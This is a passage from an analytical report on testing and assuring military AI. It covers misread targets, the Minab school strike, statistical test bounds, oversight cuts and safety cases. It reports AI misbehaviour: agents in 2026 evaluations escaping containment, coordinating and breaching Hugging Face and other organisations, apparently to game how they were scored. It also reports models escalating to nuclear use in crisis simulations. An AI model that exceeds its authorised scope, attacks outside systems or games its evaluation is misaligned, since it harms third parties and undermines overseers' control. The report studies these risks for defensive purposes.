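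Approval is more reliable when ordinary software enforces it and shows the exact recipient, file or command. A description written by the model could hide the attack, as the successful entries in the competition did. Even an accurate screen fails if an officer sees hundreds of requests a day and approves them by habit, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse. David C also advises logging failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. An enemy who practises on a public copy of the same model would leave fewer failed attempts in the log.

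He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. A headquarters can probably accept the risk for an assistant that summarises news, and have an analyst check the important claims. An agent that reads material from the enemy and can issue orders without review is much harder to justify, given the measured success rates.

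## Failures that need no attacker

Even if nobody tampers with it, a military AI system can misread an unfamiliar scene or stop because two pieces of software conflict. Its operators may also rely on it for checks that its makers never built in. In documented cases where the cause is known, old data, software settings or a broken part caused the failure more often than a model's error did.

### Unfamiliar conditions and confident errors

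A test score applies only to conditions like those of the test. Under distribution shift, when the conditions in use differ from those in the training data, the same model can do far worse. Take a vehicle classifier that gets 2% of clear images and 30% of snowy images wrong. If 5% of the test images show snow, the overall error rate is:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

On a winter front where 80% of the images show snow, the rate becomes:

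0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 30% = 24.4%

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven, the American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* still gave the 60% figure in March 2026. The image models have probably improved since 2024, but the US Department of Defense does not seem to have published newer results.

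A building can also change its purpose while looking much the same from above, as when a barracks becomes a school. A model that takes the building's purpose from an old database will then get it wrong, however well it recognises buildings.

Classifiers can be very confident about such mistakes. A typical classifier gives each category i a raw score zᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

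pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the only categories are lorry, tank and launcher, the classifier has to put a mobile crane in one of them. Raw scores of 1, 2 and 6 would give "launcher" a probability of about 98%. That probability is relative to the other two categories and does not measure whether the crane resembles anything in the training data. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but that check makes mistakes too.

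Language models can produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. On Democracy Now!, Heidy Khlaaf described an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case, she said, a model confused "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list. Khlaaf is a critic of military AI, and one mistranslation does not give an error rate. But an officer who reads no Arabic could not have noticed the mistake.

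### Rare targets and trusting operators

Like a scan for rare backdoors, a search for rare targets can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers, and that a detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. If p is the share of vehicles that are launchers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is:

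pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| False-alarm rate | Launchers found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | About 100 | About 16% |
| 5%, in worse field conditions | 19 | 499 | About 4% |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because finding all 20 launchers would raise the share of correct alerts only from 16% to 17%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19%.

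The share of alerts that are correct also depends on where operators search. If intelligence has already narrowed the search to 200 vehicles, ten of them launchers, 83% of alerts from the same detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would be correct. A supplier could truthfully quote either 83% or 16% for the same model, so a defence user needs to know how rare the target was in the test.

An analyst who checks each alert can remove many of the errors. In the 16% case, an analyst who rejects 90% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real launchers would raise the share of alerts that are real to about 64%. But if the analyst usually defers to the software and rejects only one false alert in five, the share would rise to just 19%.

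Worse field conditions make such over-reliance more likely because they give the analyst more alerts to check. At two minutes per alert, the 119 alerts in the first case take about four hours and the 518 in the second take more than 17. An analyst who falls behind has a strong reason to check each alert less closely, even though more of them are wrong.

Over-reliance on automation predates machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that crews had learned in training to trust the software.

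Suppliers' tests seldom measure this kind of trust. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that companies mainly test models in static, controlled conditions, which reveal little about how people use the models under time pressure in a military hierarchy.

### Stalled boats and a fire in Oregon

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) described failed tests of equipment from Anduril, the company that led the Army's NGC2 prototype. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, more than a dozen drone boats stopped in May 2025 while the US Navy was launching 30 that used Anduril's Lattice software. The boats had rejected their inputs and automatically switched to idle, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning.

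Four sailors wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which quotes the Journal's article. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely.

Any uncrewed vehicle needs a default action for when it receives an order it cannot use or loses contact with its operator. Stopping may be safe on an empty sea but dangerous among other ships, and carrying on with old orders can be worse. The Daily Upside reported complaints from Ukrainian personnel that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Jamming is an attack, but a mountain or a broken antenna can also cut off a signal.

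In August 2025 one of Anduril's interceptor drones crashed during a counter-drone test and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, though Sherwood News places the fire in California. The table separates the reported causes of this and other failures.

| Failure in 2025 | Reported cause | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril-controlled boats stopped, May | Boats rejected their inputs | Configuration or integration |
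| Moving drone boat hit a stalled one, July | Software glitch in the stalled boat | Software, type unclear |
| Engine damage to Anduril's uncrewed jet, August | Mechanical issue | Mechanical |
| Interceptor crash and fire, August | Not stated | Unknown |
| Ghost X drone crashed near soldiers in Germany | Rotor malfunction, according to Anduril | Mechanical |
| Two Altius drones crashed, November | Not stated | Unknown |

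The July collision involved boats from two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea, according to Reuters. Mid Bay News reported the rotor fault, which Anduril said it had repaired.

None of the reported causes is clearly a model misinterpreting sensor data. Yet OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor based on news reports, classified the Altius and Ghost failures as an AI hazard because the drones use AI and had malfunctioned. A count compiled this way would include mechanical faults such as broken rotors, so it cannot show how often the models fail.

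Anduril answered its critics in an essay that Defense Tech Signals identifies as *How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built*. The company said it tests constantly and fails often to improve. It accused reporters of picking a few isolated incidents from thousands of tests a year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established companies were trying to knock it down.

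Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said the fire covered only 0.0002% of the test site, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). That percentage implies a site of about 11 million acres, roughly the size of Switzerland, so it is a poor measure of how serious the fire was. He made a more useful comparison with Camp Pendleton, a Marine base that he said has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons.

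Anduril's general argument is reasonable, because a test programme with no failures is probably too easy. But the company has not given a failure rate. DroneXL (2025) noted that Anduril cited 2,000 hours of use for the Altius without saying how often the drone succeeded. The four sailors also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and complained of continuing safety violations, neither of which frequent testing would excuse.

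### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Defense Department held an internal inquiry into the part AI had played but has not released its report. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest public account, based on interviews with officials who spoke anonymously.

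The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its replacement is years late. Maven therefore had the site listed as a military facility and recommended it as a target for the first day.

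The original error was thus a data and integration fault that predated the use of Maven. However, the officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts are compatible, because the staff were counting on a check that Palantir had not agreed to provide. Palantir has since added one, which has reportedly caught some anomalies.

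Speed probably made the old error more dangerous. Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one target record in 1,000 were badly out of date and nobody checked, a campaign against 100 targets would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such record, and a campaign against 1,000 targets would have a 63% chance.

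The department had also cut about 90% from the teams that assess danger to civilians. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised the alarm. The government was responsible for the database, the deadline and the staffing, so the case offers little support for the claim that supplier control makes failures more likely.

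Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported an early version of the opposing view. His sources blamed analysts who had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objected to asking whether AI had misidentified the school, because that question separates the software from the people and databases around it. The officials' later account supports this objection, since they described human errors that Maven did not catch and may have made easier to miss.

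A test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gives some reason to doubt Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this error. Its researchers showed leading models public satellite images from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. In other simulated scenarios, models mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for targets, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026).

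The test does not fully refute Albergotti, who had in mind AI that could search the web or compare new images with old ones. It is also not evidence about the February strike, because Anthropic did not release Opus 5.5 until September. But the models rarely refused to help, and no safety filter blocked a request. The department had worried in court that Claude would refuse military tasks, but the problem in this test was that it complied and gave wrong answers. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's leading models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

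In October the department planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). On 22 November the cause of the strike was still not public, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

### Language models in simulated crises

Military staff who use a language model to summarise reports may eventually ask it what to do next. Researchers have studied how models are likely to answer by having them play national leaders or military commanders in simulated crises.

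*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

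*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often three newer models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, chose civilian or dual-use targets (those with both civilian and military uses) and how many simulated civilian deaths they accepted. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

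There are good reasons to doubt that these rates would hold in a real crisis. A simulation has no real casualties, and a model may treat it as a game or as fiction. The researchers also chose the list of actions, and including many kinds of attack makes a model more likely to choose one. In a real headquarters, people could reject the model's advice, though they might escalate too. Lamparth and colleagues addressed that last point in 2024 by comparing models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions.

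The differences between models are more useful to a buyer than the absolute rates. Llama, for example, struck civilian targets at almost four times Gemini's rate. Payne's result suggests that a test without time pressure could miss the behaviour that matters most. None of these studies covered a military-tuned model, and all predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

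An agent can also do its work competently while taking actions nobody authorised. The clearest cases from 2026 happened in AI companies' own tests.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them.

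Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

Containment failed again at OpenAI in September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. The Associated Press reported that the company had also disclosed incidents over the summer in which its agents probed US government websites, and that it then paused training of its latest models.

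On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

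These cases show that two of the most experienced developers could not always keep agents inside a test environment. The Hugging Face attack also shows that a developer may fail to recognise its own agents' work for days. This should seriously concern defence users, who will usually know less about the model than its developer does.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often a military agent would overstep. The Hugging Face attack and the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July came from tests of hacking ability, in which the agents had tools and goals suited to breaking into computers. An agent that drafts procurement papers on GenAI.mil has neither, if its permissions are set properly. No public report describes one of the portal's agents causing a comparable breach, though the department doesn't publish a count of incidents.

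Military cyber operations are a closer match, because an agent used in them would have similar tools and real targets. If it entered a third country's network by mistake, that country might reasonably take the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

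## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough

No amount of testing can show that a system will never fail. A defence user has to decide how often each kind of failure is tolerable, then gather enough evidence that the system fails less often than that. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers have taken over that decision and now offer general tests instead of that evidence.

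### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They want public bodies to set a risk threshold for each military use of AI. A system whose risk exceeds the threshold could not enter service until someone reduced that risk.

They take this approach from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr believed that technical experts should estimate a risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide whether the benefits justify it. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life.

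Safety depends on how many people a single event could kill, as well as on the total number of deaths. Engineers therefore separate individual risk, one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. If a whole army uses the same foundation model, a fault in it adds more to societal risk than scattered human mistakes do, because the fault could affect every unit on the same day.

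International bodies have not agreed on limits of this kind for AI, so developers have set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West quote one developer's aim of showing that its models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". The aim includes no number and no definition of catastrophe, so a tester could not check it in the way they could check a claim that a detector misses at most one ambulance in 1,000.

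Their history of older thresholds is slightly oversimplified, since at least two examples involved little public deliberation. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further precautions. An earlier version called an accident "improbable" if its probability was below one in a million. According to 2005 slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose the numbers, and one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable.

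Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing on a narrower point, that the company selling a system should not be the one that accepts its risk. The military standard keeps those roles separate. Khlaaf and Myers West also concede that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, while suppliers replace their models within months. A defence ministry that waited for a national consensus would have no limits to apply in the meantime.

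### Integrity levels and the American military standard

Safety integrity levels (SILs) are one established way to express a threshold. They come from civilian engineering and state how reliably a protective function must work when it is needed. An example would be software that blocks a weapon's release if a hospital is inside the danger area. Khlaaf and Myers West give these figures:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
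|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. If a weapon would otherwise endanger a hospital 100 times a year, a blocking function that failed 1% of the time would leave one such event a year. At a failure rate of 0.01%, there would be one every 100 years. For functions that run constantly, such as steering, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

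An integrity level applies to the whole function, including sensors and switches, so it cannot be determined from a model's accuracy score. As a rough comparison, though, even SIL 1 requires a function to work at least 90% of the time, while Maven's reported accuracy in 2024 was about 60%.

MIL-STD-882E sets out a process rather than a single number to meet. Engineers identify each hazard, rate its severity and probability, find ways to remove or reduce it, and check that those measures work. An official then accepts the remaining risk in writing. The process covers hardware and software from design to disposal, but a supplier has to follow it only if the contract says so.

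This process is hard to apply to software because past failures are a poor guide to how often a new program will fail. The standard therefore also grades software by how much control it has and how severe the consequences of its failure could be. Software that can act on its own and could kill someone needs the most rigorous analysis and testing. An office assistant would need less than an autonomous vehicle, even if both used the same model.

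But engineers normally apply that extra rigour by tracing each requirement to the design and code that implement it, which they cannot do with a model's weights. According to a speaker's 2023 slides from NDIA, the standard contained no guidance on machine learning and was under revision.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. For a driverless supply lorry, the main claim might be that it will hit a person no more than once in a million kilometres on one base's roads. Supporting claims would be that the lorry detects people in time, that it brakes if the detector fails, and that a remote operator can stop it. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as track tests or brake inspections.

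A good safety case also records reasons the argument might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. One defeater might be that nobody has tested whether the detector recognises a person lying in the road. The team would then have to run that test or narrow the claim.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI laboratories use the term "safety case". Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, describes a target for a model's robustness that is "set based on a safety case". In traditional practice, the target comes from a risk analysis, and the safety case shows whether the system meets it. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case could choose one its model already meets.

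Traditional safety cases can fail too. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case rested largely on the assumption that the Nimrod was safe, and that it missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Even a well-structured safety case therefore needs someone independent to look for flaws in its argument.

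### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial's result does not affect another's. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, luck is an unlikely explanation for a clean record. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

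The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a failure rate is below 1%, the table's upper limit for SIL 2, takes about 300 trials with no failures. Showing that it is below 0.01%, the upper limit for SIL 4, takes about 30,000. At five test flights a day, 30,000 flights would take more than 16 years.

If the system fails once, the team needs about 470 trials, instead of 300, to show a failure rate below 1%. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A supplier that wants to pass reliably therefore has to build a system with a failure rate well below 1%.

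Layers of protection can reduce the number of trials needed. If a detector and a separate emergency brake each fail no more than 1% of the time, and they fail independently, both will fail no more than 0.01% of the time. A team could support that figure with roughly 300 trials of each layer rather than 30,000 of the whole system. The smaller number isn't enough if the layers share a weakness. For example, two cameras that feed the same image model could both miss the same camouflaged vehicle.

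The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred images from ten flights could amount to as few as ten independent trials if the weather on each flight determines whether the model works. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

### Snow, new versions and an enemy who chooses

The 3/n rule covers only conditions like those in the test. If 300 trials all succeed but only 15 took place in snow, the overall failure rate is bounded at 1%, but the tests show only that the rate in snow is below about 18%. A defence user that expects a winter war needs 300 successful trials in snow to reach the 1% bound there. Simulation can supply thousands of snowy scenes cheaply, but someone has to show that failures in the simulator match failures outdoors. Shrestha and colleagues' decal was less effective in photographs than in simulation, which suggests that the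 match can be poor.

Updates add another problem because, strictly speaking, the old trials tested a different model. If a supplier released a new version every month, a buyer that wanted to show a failure rate below 0.1% would have to run about 3,000 new trials on each version, or 36,000 a year. Repeating the same 3,000 tests each time would be cheaper and would catch many new faults. But after a few rounds the developer may have adjusted the model to those tests, and the score would be a weaker guide to how the model handles new cases.

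Choosing among several versions can also produce a false pass. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 trials. The chance that at least one version has no failures is about 63%. The buyer needs either to know how many versions failed before one passed or to run a fresh test on the chosen version.

An adversary undermines the calculation more seriously by looking for the rare inputs that defeat a model. If one input in 1,000 defeats it, 300 random trials have a 74% chance of including none of those inputs.

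Evidence that a system can resist attackers therefore has to come from people who search for weaknesses. A useful report would describe how skilled they were, how long they worked and whether they had the model's weights. Finding nothing would be some reassurance, but there is no equivalent of the 3/n rule, because a better team might succeed the next day. CAISI's new hijacking attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, succeeded far more often than the older ones, although the model had not changed.

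### A benchmark score and a mission requirement

The established process for military systems is test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, including the safety requirements. Validation checks whether it serves its purpose where people will use it, without unacceptable risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West mention an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from the mobile phones connected to nearby masts. Even if such software counted phones perfectly and passed verification, it would fail validation, because young children seldom have phones and some people's batteries are flat.

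A general benchmark gives a model many tasks and reports an overall score. Consider a language model that translates intercepted Arabic messages for analysts who nominate targets:

| | General benchmark | Mission test |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Questions on many subjects | Messages in the dialects and sound quality the unit receives |
| Failure | Any wrong answer, usually with equal weight | A translation that changes a person, place or weapon |
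| Pass mark | Usually none, a higher score is better | A maximum error rate fixed beforehand |
| What the testers examine | The model | The model, the surrounding software and trained users under time pressure |

If 200 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions are in Arabic, a model could get all 200 wrong and lose only two percentage points. An accurate overall score of 95% would then be no use to a unit that needs the model to work in Arabic.

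Errors also accumulate when one AI system's output feeds another. If translation, name matching, location and ranking are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. Testing each component separately would not reveal this unless someone combined the results, which is why military testers finish with trials of the whole system.

Khlaaf and Myers West compare the problem to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type, rather than certifying vehicles in general. They criticise Britain's AI Security Institute and Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense created to assess generative AI, for evaluating broad capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice.

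### Fewer testers at the US Department of Defense

A buyer can trust a mission test more if the testers do not depend on the programme's success. The US Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, for this purpose in 1983. The campaign group POGO explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational testing checks whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specification.

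The office must approve test plans and report results for programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion to buy, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). A $200 million contract for commercial AI falls below both figures, so the law may never have required the office to examine the models on GenAI.mil. The office's role matters mainly for the larger weapons and command systems that contain AI.

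On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, and to end its contractor support within seven days. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that were not required by law and slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed sources in the Golden Dome article said another reason was senior leaders' frustration with the office's plan to oversee that missile defence project. Both accounts could be true, since an official who thinks testing causes delay would especially dislike seeing it applied to a favoured programme.

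Before the cut, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. Even with the shorter list, a civilian staff of 30 would have almost six programmes per post, compared with about two before.

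The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff of the testing office said they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It identified a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening.

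The gap may be widest in fast-track programmes. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on one accelerated purchasing route, and its staff feared that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The 2026 defence act required the department to request enough money for the office to do its duties. In an August letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic members of Congress said the department was not doing so.

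The department also removed the office's annual reports from public view. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but the law already lets the office classify the details if it also gives Congress an unclassified version. Removing everything also deprives allies that buy the same equipment of the findings.

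The department's Responsible AI division was also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were still unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The assessment framework that the US Congress ordered in section 1533 must match the depth of testing to the risk of each use, which will require people with both technical and military knowledge.

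Government AI institutes fill part of the gap. CAISI and the British institute test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether users can get round a model's safeguards, and whether outsiders can hijack an agent. Their staff are independent of the suppliers, although they often need a supplier's consent to examine a model before release. These tests help a defence user compare models, but they do not show whether a targeting aid built on one of those models will recognise an ambulance in dust when a tired operator is using it.

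### Where general tests and human comparisons are useful

Suppliers can reasonably object that a general model has no single use to certify. Nobody could write a separate requirement for each task that GenAI.mil's users invent, and a strict rule might leave them with no tool. The objection holds for low-risk office work, where a general benchmark, security tests and a person who reads the output are probably enough. It also holds for weaknesses that affect every use of a model, such as a tendency to obey hidden instructions, because measuring those from scratch for each task would be wasteful.

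The objection fails once an integrator builds the model into a targeting aid or a vehicle. That system has a stated purpose, known users and foreseeable hazards, even if the model inside has many other uses. The supplier can help the defence user test the model for that purpose, even if it cannot say how the model will behave in every setting.

Human performance is another proposed standard. Khlaaf and Myers West reject it, partly because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. They also argue that safety concerns the harm a system may cause while doing its job, not whether it does the job as well as a person.

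If people already do a dangerous task badly, requiring a machine to meet a threshold that they have never met could keep a better machine out of use and lead to avoidable deaths. A commander who must choose between an analyst and an AI model needs to know which makes fewer harmful mistakes under the same conditions. The published comparison between Maven and soldiers was useful for this reason, although it favoured the soldiers.

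A lower error rate than human analysts' is not enough to show that a model is safe enough. If analysts assess 100 targets a day and get 4% wrong, switching to a model that assesses 1,000 and gets 2% wrong raises the number of daily errors from four to 20. Analysts also tend to make different mistakes from one another, so colleagues may notice them, whereas copies of one model repeat the same mistake everywhere. The comparison has to include the total harm and the worst single event, as well as the average error.

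### Dangers that capability tests can find

Traditional hazard analysis depends on people imagining what might go wrong. That works fairly well for a brake or a valve, which can do only a few things, but less well for an agent that can write software and find its own route to a goal. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a hazard analysis of a computer security test could easily have left out the risk of an attack on another company.

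Capability tests can show that an agent is able to escape from a test environment or break into a server. If it is, the defence user needs stronger containment, whether or not the agent was meant to do those things. On this point supporters of capability tests have the better argument, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that adapting safety methods to such evaluations can be constructive. Red-teaming also allows a search for worst cases, which random trials do not.

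These tests cannot measure how often a system will fail in ordinary use. An agent that is unable to hack a server may still send ammunition to the wrong unit. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts at a difficult task has shown that it can do the task, which matters for containment, but nobody would rely on it to do so.

### When delay costs more than failure

Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was right that troops face danger while they wait. In 2007 the United States ordered thousands of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq before it had finished testing them, because roadside bombs were killing soldiers in less protected ones. The existing danger was large and well documented, and a heavily armoured vehicle was very likely to be safer.

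Whether the same reasoning holds for an AI system depends on numbers that officials rarely publish. Suppose a drone-defence system would save four lives a month, so delaying it for three more months of testing would lead to 12 deaths. If there were a 30% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50 people, and the tests were certain to find it, testing would save 15 lives on average, more than the 12 lost to the delay. At a 20% chance, testing would save only ten, and immediate use would be better. Testing can also continue after a limited release, if someone monitors the results and has the authority to withdraw the system.

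The argument for speed is weaker as a reason to cut testers. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that a smaller office might speed up fielding, but with less independent scrutiny. But testing is often slow because it starts late. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's policies for most of its weapons spending largely failed to provide for involving testers early or testing in repeated short rounds. Testers who are involved early can report an unsafe default action while it exists only in a design document, when correcting it takes days and doesn't delay anyone in the field.

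## Assurance from purchase to withdrawal

A test result applies to one version of a system, and a commercial supplier may replace that version within months. A defence user therefore needs controls from the first draft of the contract until it withdraws the system.

A hypothetical headquarters wants a commercial language model to summarise intelligence reports on an air-gapped classified network. About 2,000 reports arrive each working day, some from its own side's agencies and others copied from foreign news sites. The supplier issues a new version of the model every quarter, and an integrator installs it on the headquarters' servers. Twelve analysts use the summaries to decide which reports to read in full.

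Before inviting bids, the headquarters defines a serious error as a summary that omits or reverses a fact about a threat to its own forces or to civilians. It will accept such errors in no more than 1% of summaries. It also names an officer who can stop the process at any step.

| Step | Evidence | Who produces it | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Error limit and list of forbidden actions | Headquarters | Nobody will set a limit |
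| Contract | Terms on access, notice, incidents and fixed versions | Supplier and integrator | Supplier refuses access for testers or the right to keep a version |
| Delivery | Component inventory, training records, signed files | Supplier and integrator | A file fails its signature check or is missing from the inventory |
| Installation | List of permissions, logs from a trial run | Integrator and security staff | The model can reach data or tools it does not need |
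| Testing | Error rate on realistic reports, results of attempted attacks | Independent testers | Too many serious errors, or one planted report alters the summary of another |
| Update | The same evidence for the new version | Supplier, integrator and testers | The new version misses the limit or fails on a critical kind of report |
| Use | Weekly error counts, incident reports | Analysts, security staff and supplier | Errors reach the alarm level |
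| Exit | Trial of a replacement, exported data, deletion records | Headquarters and supplier | Final payment waits until the records are complete |

### What official guidance covers

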